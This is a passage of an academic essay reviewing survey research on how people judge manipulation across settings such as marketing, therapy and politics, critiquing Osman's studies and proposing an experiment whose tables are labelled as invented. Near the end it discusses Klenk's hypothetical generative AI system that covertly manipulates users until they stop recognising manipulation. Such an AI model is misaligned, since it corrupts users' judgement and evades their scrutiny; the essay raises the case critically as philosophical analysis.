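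Three coders sorted the answers. About 45% concerned marketing, including advertising and sales, and 18% concerned research, such as psychology experiments. Politics accounted for 6%, media for 5% and therapy for 4%. Another 18%, including answers about casinos, dating and police tactics, fitted none of these categories. The pattern did not differ reliably between the four countries.

Osman suggests that marketing came first because people have associated advertising with subliminal messages since the 1950s, so it is the example that comes to mind most easily. Nearly half of those who wrote about advertising mentioned subliminal messages or something similar. If Osman is right, the 45% reflects how easily people think of marketing as an example, rather than how much of the manipulation in their lives they attribute to it.

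Osman also reports that more men than women gave marketing examples, 106 against 72. But the sample contained 232 men and 163 women, so the proportions were nearly equal, at 46% and 44%. The finding that liberals were more likely than others to mention marketing has the same problem, because more than half the participants were liberals.

The question also asked only about influence on the unconscious, which is close to assuming the hidden influence criterion. Participants had no reason to mention a teenager who nags for a phone or a mother whose guilt trips are obvious to her daughter. The three later papers, all with "outside of awareness" in their titles, keep this restriction, so they cannot show whether people think manipulation has to be hidden.

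### Ratings of sixteen examples

For the second experiment, Osman chose sixteen of the volunteered examples, reworded them, and had 198 new participants from the same countries rate them. Five examples came from marketing: advertising jingles, messages that flash past too quickly to notice, "buy two get one free" offers, supermarket goods at eye level, and car sales staff who ask leading questions. Another five came from research, including a study that gives people sugar cubes presented as pills and one that plays messages to people while they sleep. Two came from therapy, both about hypnosis. Two came from politics and were about coaching party leaders in how to dress and speak, and targeted advertisements. The last two were about social media.

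Participants answered four questions about each example on a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 10 ("completely"): how far the method influenced the behaviour unconsciously, how far the behaviour resulted from free choice, how far it resulted from conscious intentions formed beforehand, and how far it was under conscious control. A third experiment repeated the procedure with 100 people in Britain.

Osman expected that people who rated unconscious influence higher would rate freedom lower. The two ratings were unrelated in the second experiment and had a weak negative relationship in the third.

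The setting made little difference to how much unconscious influence people saw. The differences were not statistically significant in the second experiment and only just significant in the third. Setting had more effect on the ratings of free will, prior intention and conscious control. Osman measured its effect with partial eta squared, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings associated with setting, after excluding variation from other measured sources such as stable differences between participants. For these three ratings, the values ranged from .05 to .17 across the two experiments, which psychologists would usually call small to large effects.

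Osman then compared the ratings within each setting. The table gives the average rating of unconscious influence minus the average rating of free will, so a positive number means people rated unconscious influence higher.

| Setting | Number of examples | Experiment 2 (198 people) | Experiment 3 (100 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | 2 | +2.14 | +2.86 |
| Research | 5 | +1.76 | +2.35 |
| Media | 2 | 0.00 (not reliable) | +0.93 |
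| Marketing | 5 | −0.43 | +0.31 (not reliable) |
| Politics | 2 | −1.22 | −0.52 (not reliable) |

The results for therapy and research replicated, and the ratings of prior intention and conscious control followed the same pattern. The results for politics replicated only in part. In the second experiment, people rated free will, intention and control all above unconscious influence. In the third, only the difference for intention was reliable. Osman writes that intention was rated higher than unconscious influence, but the sign of the difference implies that it was rated lower.

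The marketing results are even more confusing. Osman first writes that people in the second experiment rated free will and conscious control higher than unconscious influence, then summarizes the same comparison by saying they rated both lower, and in the discussion says they rated both higher. The printed differences, −0.43 for free will and +1.30 for control, match neither version. Under the convention used for the other settings, they would mean that people rated free will slightly above unconscious influence and control well below it.

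The free will figure is probably right, since its sign agrees with two of the three descriptions. The control figure could be positive or negative. In every other setting, the gaps for free will and control were within 0.4 points of each other, so neither +1.30 nor −1.30 looks right next to the free will figure of −0.43. The third experiment doesn't settle the sign, because none of its marketing differences was reliable.

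It would therefore be rash to conclude that people feel in control when they shop. But Queen Mary University of London drew that conclusion in its press release for the paper, *People think marketing and political campaigns use psychology to influence their behaviours*, and added to the headline that people don't believe the tactics work.

To find out whether settings differ from one another, comparing their gaps matters more than testing whether each gap differs reliably from zero. The differences between settings replicated better than Osman's own summary suggests. The five settings came out in the same order both times. Every gap was between 0.6 and 0.9 points higher in the third experiment than in the second, so the distances between settings hardly changed. For example, therapy and politics were 3.36 points apart in the second experiment and 3.38 in the third. People evidently judge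 these sixteen examples differently, and fairly consistently, but it is less clear that they do so because the examples come from different settings.

### Why people might feel freer in some settings

Osman considers two explanations. People may be right about how much freedom they keep in each situation. Or they may insist on being responsible for their actions when the outcome matters to them, as in voting and buying things, but be comfortable deferring to a professional such as a hypnotherapist or a medical researcher. Osman adds that this may depend on what people think the influencer intends, which the experiments did not measure.

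The idea about professionals fits hypnotherapy well, but the research examples less well. Someone who visits a hypnotist to stop smoking wants to be influenced, and has no reason to insist that they quit of their own free will. But a volunteer who swallows a sugar cube believing it contains a drug has trusted the researcher without agreeing to be misled about what is in it.

The idea about stakes has a different problem, which is that it has been applied to shopping inconsistently. In 2020, shopping was counted among the things that matter to people, which explained why they claimed to be in control of it. In Neuroscience News' *Free Will*, a 2023 article for general readers, Osman uses shopping as an example of something that doesn't matter to them, saying that people may not care if advertising steers them from one cheap toothpaste to another. Osman contrasts this with voting, where people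 want the choice to be their own and so are more likely to believe that nobody is manipulating them or that they are immune.

Perhaps buying a car matters and buying toothpaste does not. But Osman's 2020 experiments did not ask how much each choice mattered to the participants, so one can assign the stakes afterwards to suit whatever the ratings turn out to be. A proper test would vary the stakes within one setting, for instance by comparing targeted advertisements in a general election with the same advertisements in a vote on the name of a new ferry. If people guard their sense of choice where the stakes are high, they should claim more freedom in the election. (Whether such a motive would make their ratings untrustworthy is a further question.)

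### Manipulating people and manipulating me

The sixteen examples describe influence on "people" rather than on the person answering, which Osman and Bechlivanidis call a general stance. Someone who takes a personal stance thinks about situations in which they may have been manipulated themselves. If people are protecting their own sense of freedom, their answers ought to differ between the two stances.

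*Public perceptions of manipulations on behavior outside of awareness* (Osman and Bechlivanidis, 2024) compares the general and personal stances. The first study, with 222 people, used the general stance and replicated the earlier finding that the relationship between perceived manipulation and feelings of freedom and control depends on the setting. The second and third studies, with 377 and 283 people, used the personal stance. Participants rated free choice, intention and control, as well as how responsible, certain, satisfied and concerned they were. Age, gender, education, politics and religion made no substantial difference to the answers.

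However, the settings where people most suspected manipulation without awareness differed by stance. People who took the general stance rated research and therapy highest, while those who took the personal stance put media and marketing first.

A likely reason is that few people have been hypnotised or had messages played to them in a sleep laboratory, whereas almost everyone sees advertisements every day. Someone can believe that hypnosis is much more powerful than advertising but that advertising has influenced her more. So even people who agree on both points may name different settings as the most manipulative, depending on whether they are thinking of how powerful a technique is or how much it has affected them.

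*Impact of personalizing experiences of manipulation outside of awareness on autonomy* (Osman and Bechlivanidis, 2024) took the personal stance further. Two of its studies, with 111 and 106 people, emphasised that participants could have been manipulated in situations like the ones described. Two more, with 106 and 104 people, emphasised that they had been. The more personal the scenario, the stronger the negative correlation between manipulation and free will.

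The stronger correlation suggests that people see manipulation and freedom as more opposed when they imagine themselves as the target. When judging other people, they seem to accept that someone can be both manipulated and free. The result does not show that people felt less free on average when they imagined themselves as the target, because the correlation would also strengthen if those who doubted that the tactic worked on them reported more freedom.

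In most of the data, people report both manipulation and free choice. In the Neuroscience News article, Osman pools eight studies in which 1,230 participants gave a total of over 14,000 ratings of manipulation and over 14,000 of free choice. Only 3.7% of the free choice ratings were 0 (no free choice) and 8.4% were 10 (complete free choice). For manipulation, 3.4% were 0 and 9% were 10. Most answers fell in between on both scales, and most of the studies found no reliable correlation between the two. Osman suggests this is because people tend not to expect the methods to work very well on them.

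### Setting or technique?

It is hard to infer from the sixteen examples that setting affects people's judgements, because the examples from different settings also used different techniques. Both therapy examples were about hypnosis. If people think hypnosis leaves a person with little control, they will give therapy low ratings for control whatever they believe about therapists. A therapist who made a client feel guilty about missing a session might have received ratings much like those for the car sales staff. Osman makes this point when discussing the results, noting that the public associates hypnosis, placebos and messages during sleep with a loss of conscious control.

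The small number of examples makes this worse, since therapy, politics and media had only two each. Ratings from 198 people give a precise estimate of what people think of the two political examples, but not of what they think of political manipulation in general. If the examples had been an anonymous smear and a fake letter from the tax office, politics might have ended up at the other end of the table.

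What the influence was meant to change also differed between settings. In marketing it was mostly what people bought, and in politics whom they supported. In four of the five research examples, it was a belief, an attitude, a perception or a person's "mind". People decide what to buy, but they do not usually decide to expect a pill to work. Participants may have given research low ratings for free choice because it is odd to call an expectation freely chosen, and not because they thought that researchers take freedom away. This explanation fits the middling ratings for media, where the examples were about people's opinions and ways of thinking.

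Two pairs of examples describe nearly the same technique in different settings. Targeted advertisements appear under both politics and social media, in nearly the same words, and messages that flash past too quickly to notice appear under both marketing and research. If people judged the two examples in each pair differently, that would be much better evidence that setting matters. Osman's 2020 analysis averages the ratings within each setting, so it cannot show whether they did.

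In a more detailed analysis in the paper on personalised experiences, Osman and Bechlivanidis combined eight studies to find which settings and individual scenarios showed the strongest link between manipulation and free will. These were probably their four new studies and four earlier ones, since the sample sizes add up to exactly 1,230. The link was strongest in scenarios that people typically associate with the unconscious, such as sleep research, subliminal priming, subliminal advertising and hypnotherapy. Priming here means flashing up a word or picture to affect how someone responds to the next thing they see.

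These scenarios come from three different settings. Subliminal advertising belongs to marketing, along with jingles and supermarket shelves, but in this analysis it is grouped with hypnosis, as one would expect if people were responding mainly to the technique. But the analysis concerns how closely the two ratings are related, so people could still think that the same technique leaves them freer in a shop than in a laboratory.

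It is unclear which setting some examples belong to. Osman's paper counts the sugar cubes as research, but Queen Mary University of London describes placebo treatments as therapeutic. Moving that example to therapy would leave four examples in research and three in therapy, and would change both averages even if everyone's answers stayed the same.

### When people rate their own examples

Osman and Bechlivanidis's *Folk beliefs about where manipulation outside of awareness occurs* (2025), the largest of the studies, found much less difference between settings. Its 961 participants, who lived in 27 countries, each described a personal experience in which they suspected unconscious manipulation. They then rated how aware they had been of the manipulation, how successful it was, how much free choice they had and how concerned they were, among other things. Marketing again made up 45% of the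 examples, research and media 11% each, politics 3% and therapy 2%.

The setting of the example did not reliably predict people's ratings of free choice, awareness or most of the other things they were asked about. Neither did their age, gender, education, religion, politics or place of residence. Whatever the setting, participants believed they kept some free choice even if they had been manipulated.

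This seems to contradict the earlier results, but there are several ways to reconcile them. The most interesting is that people asked for an experience of manipulation will probably pick one that was strong enough to notice and remember. Someone giving an example from politics may describe the one advertisement that nearly changed her vote, and not the hundreds she ignored. If everyone does this, examples from different settings will be similar in strength even if the typical influences in those settings are not. In the earlier experiments, Osman chose the examples, and some of them, like the supermarket shelves, were rather mild.

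The 27-country study was also less able to detect differences between settings. When each participant rates all sixteen examples, someone who gives high numbers does so in every setting, so the habit has little effect on the comparison. In the 27-country study each person rated a single experience, so differences in how people use the scale are mixed up with differences between settings. Only about nineteen of the 961 people (2%) described an experience from therapy, and about thirty described one from politics, so the study could easily have missed a difference of a point or so.

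The therapy examples were still typically about hypnosis and the research examples typically about psychological studies, so technique still varied with setting. The earlier differences therefore can't have disappeared only because technique stopped varying with setting.

For these reasons, the 27-country study does not rule out that setting makes a difference. It does show that the differences in the table may not always appear when people think about manipulation in their own lives. If an organisation asked its users to report their worst experience of being manipulated, the reports might look much the same in every setting, even if those users would distinguish sharply between settings on a fixed list.

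### From felt freedom to ethical seriousness

Klenk's summary covers both impact and ethical seriousness, and the two parts need separate support.

The surveys give some support to the idea that the seriousness of manipulation depends on context. Ratings of freedom and control are judgements about impact. In the two experiments with sixteen examples, these ratings differed between settings, and the settings ranked in the same order both times. But ratings of unconscious influence hardly differed, and technique, rather than setting, may explain much of the difference in the other ratings. The differences were also not reliable when people rated their own experiences. People's judgements about impact may not match the actual impact. For instance, participants closely associated subliminal advertising with a loss of freedom, but Osman maintains that it has no effect on what people buy.

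Support for the second part is much harder to find. The participants rated freedom, control, responsibility, awareness, satisfaction and concern, but not how wrong the manipulation was. In choosing the sixteen examples, Osman excluded any that included an opinion about whether the practice was good or bad, which is sensible in a study of free will because such opinions could have influenced the answers. Several of the original examples described "manipulating" voters or shoppers, but Osman reworded them to describe influencing or steering. Neither the final examples nor the four questions contain the word "manipulation", so the participants may not have regarded all sixteen examples as manipulation, let alone as wrongful manipulation.

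Felt freedom is not a good enough substitute for seriousness, even though many philosophers explain the wrong of manipulation by what it does to autonomy. Relative to the unconscious influence they saw, people thought that hypnosis left much less freedom than political campaigning did. If less freedom meant more serious manipulation, they would have to regard a hypnotist who helps a patient recover from a trauma as doing something worse than a campaign that plays on voters' fears. Very few people would accept that. The patient asked for the hypnosis, and this kind of consent may cancel the wrong altogether. Osman's suggestion that people are comfortable deferring to professionals also implies that they don't mind giving up that freedom.

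Concern is the closest thing to a moral judgement that these studies measured. *Public perceptions* includes ratings of concern, and since setting affected the pattern of ratings there, people may well have been more concerned about some settings than others. But people can be concerned about something that wrongs nobody, such as the side effects of a medicine they have agreed to take. They can also think a tactic is shabby without being concerned about it, because they are sure it would never work on them. Participants who believed that political advertising leaves their choices free could have been unconcerned for this reason and still have thought that campaigns should be ashamed of their tactics.

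The papers therefore support a narrower claim than Klenk's. How much freedom people think a hidden influence leaves them varies across familiar examples from different settings. Where they most suspect such influence depends on whether they are thinking of themselves or of people in general. People may also think manipulation is more seriously wrong in some settings than in others, but researchers have to ask about wrongness or acceptability directly to find out, as some have done.

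## Studies of how wrong or acceptable people find the same tactic in different settings

Most researchers who have asked people directly how acceptable a tactic is have asked about nudges, which change how a choice is presented to make one option more likely without removing the others. Only some nudges, such as rearranging the food in a cafeteria, are plausibly manipulation. Other researchers have studied lying, and a few studies use the word "manipulative". Klenk lists it as an open question which features of a situation affect how people think about manipulation. The existing studies suggest several, but none of these studies changes only the setting.

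### What the influence is for

The purpose of a nudge can change what people think of it even when the setting stays the same. Tannenbaum, Fox and Rogers (2017), in *On the misplaced politics of behavioural policy interventions*, gave 462 American adults neutral descriptions of five nudges, such as telling people how others behave in the same situation. Most descriptions came with a randomly assigned example of the nudge's use, such as encouraging poor families to claim food stamps or wealthy people to claim tax breaks. Participants then had to put the example aside and rate the nudge as a general policy tool. Their answers to six questions, including how ethical, coercive and manipulative the nudge was, made up a single score.

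Liberals and conservatives each approved of the nudges more when the example matched their own politics. Among people who called themselves very liberal, the estimated gap in approval between the liberal and conservative examples was 0.62 standard deviations, which psychologists would usually call a medium-sized effect. Among the very conservative, it was 0.26 in the other direction. When the description had no political example, people's politics made no reliable difference.

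In a second experiment, 355 people read about a real law that encouraged companies to enrol their employees in pension plans automatically. Some read that the Bush administration had enforced it and others that the Obama administration had, both of which were true. Approval again followed politics, with a gap of over half a standard deviation at each political extreme. But this result only just reached statistical significance, and only after the researchers left out 73 people who already knew of the law. Professional experience did not seem to prevent this bias. Tannenbaum and colleagues also found it among 107 senior state and local officials when they varied the policy goal, and found a similar but statistically uncertain bias among 48 mayors.

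So if people think a guilt appeal from a political party is worse than one from a children's hospital, they may just prefer the hospital. Comparisons between settings are especially prone to this problem because different settings tend to have different purposes. The combined score also doesn't show whether a conservative who dislikes food stamps thinks the nudge is manipulation or only thinks it is wrong.

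### Who is doing it

Niker, Reiner and Felsen (2018), in *Perceptions of Undue Influence Shed Light on the Folk Conception of Autonomy*, asked 403 Americans to imagine that someone had swayed them against re-electing their mayor. Some imagined a close friend who shared their worldview, and others an acquaintance whose worldview they did not know. The person either gave reasons or did not. Participants then rated separately, from 1 to 100, how manipulative and how objectionable the influence was.

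People rated the same influence about 15 points less manipulative and 14 points less objectionable when it came from the friend, and about 18 points less manipulative and 30 points less objectionable when it came with reasons. In a follow-up with 382 people, a shared worldview lowered the "manipulative" ratings by about 13 points, and familiarity lowered them by about 5. People apparently care more about whether the influencer shares their worldview than about how well they know the influencer, which fits the partisan result.

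Another 428 people imagined an app, recommended by a local health centre, that changed what they ate. The app either sent them reasons for eating healthily or flashed subliminal images of healthy food. People found subliminal images from a centre they trusted somewhat less objectionable, but not less manipulative, than reasons from a centre they had never used. This suggests that people can judge whether something is manipulation separately from how much they mind it, as the philosophers' two questions require. Niker and colleagues nonetheless treat both ratings as measures of a single quality, "undueness", because they correlated at about 0.6. That correlation leaves more than 60% of the variation in each rating unexplained by the other.

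A tactic's source does not always affect how people judge it. For the master's thesis *Steps towards understanding perceived manipulation in environmental government communication*, which Klenk co-supervised, Dekker (2024) showed 100 Dutch people an invented campaign that used social norms to change their energy use. Whether the campaign came from the government or an energy supplier made no difference to how manipulative or acceptable people found it. With so few participants, most of them highly educated, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. People may also have trusted the two sources about equally. *Do Europeans like nudges?* describes earlier surveys on healthy eating in which people approved more of nudges from experts and from sources that seemed to mean well.

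Dekker also varied whether the campaign gave reasons. Leaving them out made the campaigners seem more indifferent and more covert, but no more manipulative. Yet participants were more likely to call the campaign manipulative if they thought it was indifferent to giving them reasons or bypassed their reasoning. Perhaps people who already disliked the campaign rated it badly on every question.

### Whether people can see it

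Felsen, Castelo and Reiner (2013), in *Decisional enhancement and autonomy*, tested whether people prefer influences they can notice and think about, as they should if openness is what matters. The 2,775 participants, from the United States and Canada, imagined choosing between two employers, or two credit card companies, one of which ran a programme to improve people's decisions. For example, an open programme displayed the nutritional content of all the food in a company cafeteria, while a covert one put the unhealthy food in less convenient places. Participants favoured open programmes more than covert ones for decisions about eating, buying, exercising and investing, but not about productivity at work.

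The researchers suspected that people thought the productivity programme benefited only the company, so they rewrote the description so that the benefit went to the worker. The preference for openness still did not appear.

The differences between the five decisions are less certain than they look. Half the people who read about a covert programme thought it worked more on conscious than on subconscious thinking. The main analysis excluded everyone whose impression did not match the description. When everyone was included, the preference for openness was no longer significant for eating either. The study measured which employer or card company people would choose, so it cannot show whether they thought the covert programme was wrong. Someone might choose the company whose cafeteria has nutrition labels because labels are useful, without objecting to the other cafeteria.

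People do not seem to regard hidden influence as especially manipulative when they judge tactics in conversation. Muir, Dewdney and colleagues (2025), in *Social Influence across conversational contexts*, asked 164 British adults to rate forty tactics on a scale from 1 (persuasion) through 4 (manipulation) to 7 (coercion). The researchers deliberately did not specify a setting. Participants imagined only that someone wanted them to do something, such as hand over money, that they were reluctant to do and that would benefit the other person. Making the target feel guilty scored 4.49, flattery 3.64 and threats 6.60.

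Participants who gave higher scores on this scale also tended to see more potential for harm (a correlation of 0.42), but not more concealment. Being friendly and helpful scored only 2.96, although participants thought it hid the speaker's intentions better than any other tactic. They thought the use of guilt was fairly easy to see through.

This may be consistent with the research on nudges. The open method in a cafeteria is a label that gives people information, whereas the open methods in Muir and colleagues' list include threats. People may like information more than openness itself.

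Putting persuasion, manipulation and coercion on one scale also makes some averages hard to interpret. "Make a request" scored 3.52, close to manipulation, but the ratings varied so widely that many people must have put it near one end of the scale or the other. The ratings for guilt were much closer together. Ten of the forty tactics, including emotional pleas and promises of reward, fell about equally into a persuasive group and a manipulative or coercive one. Setting might matter most for these tactics, because people who cannot classify a tactic from its description alone have to rely on something else.

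People can also be aware of an influence without agreeing to it. Gerver, Banerjee and John (2024), in *Nudging against consent is effective but lowers welfare*, asked 1,518 people in the United Kingdom whether they consented to being nudged. They then made donating to charity the default for everyone, including those who had refused. The default worked equally well on those who had consented and those who had refused. Most people would probably think it worse to nudge someone who had refused. If so, the seriousness of an influence can change while its effect on behaviour stays the same.

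### What research on lying adds

People judge a lie largely by whom it helps. In experiments, *Are liars ethical?* (Levine and Schweitzer, 2014) found that participants thought people who lied for someone else's benefit were more moral than people who told the truth. *Community standards of deception* (Levine, 2022) found that people accept a lie, and want others to lie to them, when they think it prevents unnecessary harm. The truth does unnecessary harm when it hurts someone now and gives them little they can learn from or use later.

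In one of Levine's scenarios, the setting and roles stay the same, but the truth would do more harm in one version than in the other. A manager knows that an employee will soon lose their job, and the employee asks for news on a Friday afternoon. According to Chicago Booth, the business school where Levine works, just under 23% of participants said the manager could lie. That rose to 52% when the employee was getting married the next day.

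The place can also matter indirectly. One participant wanted friends to be honest about a bad outfit before they all went out, when there was still time to change, but to lie if the question came up at the bar. This applies one standard of honesty to different facts, but a researcher who compared answers about homes and bars might conclude that people have a different standard for each.

Some of this probably carries over to manipulation. Steering a dinner conversation away from a guest's divorce also prevents pointless hurt, and people would presumably approve of it for the same reason. But the lies Levine studied mostly protect the listener's feelings, whereas a guilt trip works by hurting them. Manipulators also usually want the target to do something, while the manager in the layoff case does not need the employee to do anything. People broadly agree on what a lie is, so researchers can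 ask whether a lie is acceptable without first asking whether it counts as one. They cannot assume the same agreement about what manipulation is.

Research on lying also shows that people's judgments depend on what they are asked. *Unconditional Honesty* (2023) points out that people readily justify particular lies while endorsing honesty as a policy across time and circumstances. Someone might likewise forgive a particular charity for a guilt-inducing letter but say that charities should not use guilt. If a survey asked about a particular letter in one setting and a general practice in another, it would find a difference that the settings did not cause.

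Robinson, Lewicki and Donahue published a widely used questionnaire in 2000 on how appropriate various tactics are in a negotiation. Respondents tend to accept traditional competitive tactics, such as an inflated opening demand or a pretence of being in no hurry, more readily than false promises. This supports the idea that only some tricks are acceptable in a contest. But all the questions are about negotiation, so the answers cannot show whether people would object to the same pretence from a friend or a therapist.

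### The same technique in different areas

The second study in Jung and Mellers's *American attitudes toward nudges* (2016) comes closest of any existing study to testing the effect of setting. They asked 800 Americans about defaults, which take effect unless the person chooses something else, and information nudges, which explain the benefits of the recommended option. They asked about both kinds in each of five areas, and in every case the government required the nudge. The table shows the percentage who supported each one.

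| Area | Default | Information |
|---|---|---|
| Saving water in hotels | 61% | 82% |
| Medical insurance | 57% | 88% |
| Retirement savings | 57% | 88% |
| Paying credit card bills in full | 41% | 82% |
| Organ donation | 39% | 82% |

The area made little difference to support for information, but it changed support for defaults by 22 percentage points. Nearly everyone supported information, which left less room for differences, but setting may also matter more for techniques that people have doubts about. If so, researchers who tested only one mild technique might wrongly conclude that setting hardly matters.

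The 22-point difference can't be attributed to setting because the stakes differ too much between the five areas. A hotel guest who overlooks the default reuses a towel. A cardholder who overlooks it may run out of money before the rent is due, and organ donation touches on beliefs about death and the body. Another problem is that participants said whether they would support each policy, not whether it wrongs anyone. Someone could oppose a default on credit card payments only because it seems likely to cause overdrafts.

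High stakes and a good purpose may explain why people accept some emotional appeals. In *Perceptions of COVID-19-related nudges in the Arab world*, 84% of 698 respondents approved of asking elderly people to write to their relatives and plead with them to follow the pandemic rules for the writers' sake. These letters resemble the sort of guilt appeal that Muir and colleagues' participants placed just beyond manipulation. The pandemic may explain the difference, but the elderly people really were in danger, so the letters also gave their relatives a good reason to comply.

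In the recent study *The honesty behind tears*, participants rated how manipulative people seemed when shown with or without tears in different situations. Tears raised the average rating from 3.99 to 4.44 in situations that the researchers had designed to seem manipulative, but only from 3.40 to 3.58 in other situations. This is good evidence that context matters, but not that setting does, because the situations were meant to differ in how manipulative they seemed. Situations can differ in this way within the same setting, as when a child cries at home to get out of trouble or because a pet has died.

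### A study that could isolate setting

A better study would test each of several tactics in each of several settings, keeping the stakes and the beneficiary the same. Suppose that in every version a teacher called Anna loses £10 and gets nothing she wants for it, and the person influencing her keeps the money. That person is a therapist selling a workbook, a shopkeeper selling a scarf, a candidate asking for a donation at her door, or a friend playing cards with her for money. Each of them uses undeserved guilt in one version, flattery in another and a false deadline in a third. To make her feel guilty, the therapist might say, "After all the work I've put into you, you won't even buy my book?", and the friend might complain about having driven her to the game in the rain.

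This makes twelve versions. Each setting includes a plain request for comparison, because people may object to a therapist selling things to clients at all. The guilt must be equally undeserved in every setting, since deserved guilt may not be manipulation.

Every version should be concrete and should concern Anna, not the participant. In five studies, Khon, Chen and colleagues (2026, *Lay Theories of Manipulation*) found that people's belief in the power of manipulation can weaken when they think about themselves or read concrete descriptions. Those studies measured whether people think manipulation works, but judgements of wrongness might shift in a similar way. Each version also needs several wordings, because a single wording could make the therapist seem unusually irritating and skew the result.

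Half the participants would say whether the tactic is manipulation, and the other half would rate how wrong it is from 0 to 100. If the same people answered both questions, someone who thought a bluff harmless might refuse to call it manipulation to be consistent. Each participant should read only one version, since people who saw all four settings would guess the purpose of the study. With 200 people rating the wrongness of each version, and a standard deviation of 25 points, the study would usually detect a difference of about 7 points between two versions.

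The results in the next table are invented. Each cell gives the percentage who call the influence manipulation, followed by its average wrongness.

| Tactic (invented results) | Therapy | Shop | Election | Card game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undeserved guilt | 90%, 85 | 90%, 55 | 90%, 55 | 85%, 10 |
| False deadline | 85%, 80 | 85%, 50 | 85%, 50 | 80%, 5 |
| Flattery | 60%, 60 | 60%, 30 | 60%, 30 | 55%, 5 |
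| Plain request | 5%, 35 | 5%, 5 | 5%, 5 | 5%, 5 |

Guilt adds 50 points to the wrongness rating in both therapy and a shop. The total is higher in therapy because even a plain request is rated 30 points worse there. On these numbers, people object to the therapist selling at all, and separately to the guilt, which the setting does not make any worse. In the card game, guilt adds only 5 points and the other tactics add nothing, though most people still call them manipulation. Setting would then affect how serious people think manipulation is, but barely affect whether they recognize it.

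If only 20% had called the tactics manipulation in the game, the setting would also seem to affect whether people identify a tactic as manipulation. Cohen could easily explain this, because on the cluster account an influence is less typical of manipulation when everyone expects it. But participants might also have avoided the word because it sounds like an accusation.

Someone who thinks manipulation is always pro tanto wrong would point to the 50 points that guilt adds in three very different settings. They would say the wrong is still present in the game, but the fun outweighs it, so it barely affects the overall rating. Those who think settings can cancel the wrong would say the game cancels it. They might attribute the remaining 5 points for guilt to the friend's complaint about the rain, which brings a real favour into the game. Cohen could also accept every number. The influencer always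 profits at Anna's expense, so Cohen could say that participants are condemning exploitation and not manipulation as such.

Two additions would help to show which view people's judgements follow. One is a version in which the shopkeeper makes no profit and flatters Anna into buying a scarf that she will love. The other is a question for everyone who reads this version or the card game: would it have been better to get the same result by asking plainly, if that had worked just as well and been just as pleasant? People should say yes in both cases if their judgements follow the pro tanto view, and yes for the scarf but no for the game if they follow Baron's. If they follow Cohen's, they should say no in both cases, at least if the flattery has no other fault.

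Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 70% said yes about the scarf and 10% about the game. That result would fit Baron's view best, but Cohen could reply that the 70% suspected the shopkeeper of insincerity and were objecting to a lie. To check, researchers would need another version in which the compliments are sincere but the shopkeeper gives them only because they make people buy.

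## Whether differences in people's judgements are evidence or error

Suppose researchers ran the study about Anna and found that people condemn the same guilt trip much more strongly when a therapist uses it than when a shopkeeper does. The difference might be evidence about when manipulation is wrong. It might also be a common mistake, which philosophers should explain but not build into their theories.

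### The argument from lay variation

The case for taking such a result seriously can be set out as an argument about lay judgements, meaning the judgements of ordinary people:

1. Philosophers test theories of manipulation against judgements about cases.
2. Lay judgements are also judgements about cases, and deserve similar weight.
3. Lay judgements vary with setting.
4. So a theory of manipulation should explain the variation.

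Philosophers rely on cases. Klenk's objection to the hidden influence criterion, for example, rests partly on the case of subscriptions that are tiring to cancel. According to Klenk and Fleur Jongepier, in most philosophical work on manipulation, someone proposes a set of conditions and others look for cases in which those conditions give the wrong answer.

Some philosophers deny that they use these judgements as evidence. *Experimental Philosophy* (Sytsma, Reuter and Willemsen 2026), an overview of research that uses surveys and other scientific methods in philosophy, describes the view that a good case contains an argument for its own verdict. In the subscription case, the argument might be that the company profits by wearing people down. But this supports the verdict only for someone who already thinks that wearing people down can be manipulation, so the argument still seems to rely partly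 on a judgement about the case.

Giving lay judgements the same weight as philosophers' is more controversial. Klenk and Jongepier point out that manipulation may be a technical concept that takes expertise to grasp, in which case surveys of lay people would be a poor guide to it. That seems unlikely, since people use the word in everyday complaints about their bosses and families. Klenk and Jongepier also ask whose judgements philosophers mean by "our" intuitions, since most philosophers come from rich, educated, Western societies. Surveys can at least include people from other backgrounds.

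Philosophical training also doesn't seem to protect people from error as well as one might hope. Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Professional Philosophers' Susceptibility to Order Effects and Framing Effects*, gave moral dilemmas to 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. In one dilemma, someone diverts a runaway boxcar so that it kills one person instead of five. On a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), participants rated this 3.2 on average if they read it first, and 4.2 if they had just read about someone who saves the five by pushing or dropping a person into the boxcar's path. The order affected the philosophers as much as everyone else, and even philosophers who claimed expertise on these dilemmas were affected as much. Sytsma and colleagues report that this may be because people become experts by finding out when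 they are wrong, as chess players do when they lose, but philosophers get no such feedback on their verdicts about cases.

The claim that lay judgements vary with setting has less support than it seems to. Surveys have found differences in how free people feel, but no study has isolated the effect of setting on judgements of wrongness. Such an effect is still a plausible guess.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion is ambiguous. A theory of manipulation could imply that guilt trips really are worse in therapy, or it could explain why people wrongly think so. The second kind of theory would be like an explanation of why the moon looks larger near the horizon, even though its size doesn't change. The argument supports the first kind only if lay judgements are reliable.

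### How judgements can go wrong

Klenk imagines a generative AI system that changes its users' views of what counts as manipulation. They come to regard it as legitimate persuasion when the system bypasses their reason, influences them covertly or tries to induce mistakes in them. Klenk thinks designers and regulators should not revise their theory of manipulation to match these views. If they did, the system could stop counting as manipulative by manipulating people thoroughly enough.

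Klenk concludes only that the criteria for manipulation do not depend *entirely* on what people think of it. Banknotes would stop being money if everyone stopped treating them as money. Like money, manipulation needs people and social structures, but the thought experiment suggests it could continue after everyone had stopped recognising it.

The way the users formed their new opinion discredits it. If the system had given them good arguments, for example that a hidden reminder is harmless when they have asked for one, their change of mind might have been an improvement. The thought experiment also relies on a judgement about a case, since readers have to agree that the users are mistaken. It therefore gives reason to distrust only the judgements that the influence has corrupted, not judgements about cases in general.

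One less dramatic cause of real errors may be that successful manipulation often goes unnoticed. Klenk says users have a questionable record of discovering it. People then learn about manipulation mostly from clumsy attempts, so a setting full of skilled manipulators may seem fairly harmless. This matters less in a study like the one about Anna, where participants learn what the tactic is. But they still have to guess how strongly such tactics affect people, based only on the attempts they have noticed.

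People also tend to think that others are easier to influence than they are themselves. The sociologist W. Phillips Davison named this the third-person effect in a 1983 paper on the mass media, and Khon and colleagues' studies of manipulation suggest the same tendency. If nearly everyone believes they are harder to influence than most people, many of them must be wrong. This error could create a false difference between settings. Almost everyone is a target of advertising, but far fewer people see a therapist, so participants may judge advertising by what they think it does to them and therapy by what they think it does to others. The error can also make people stricter. Someone who considers her neighbours gullible may want tighter rules on advertising than she would want for herself.

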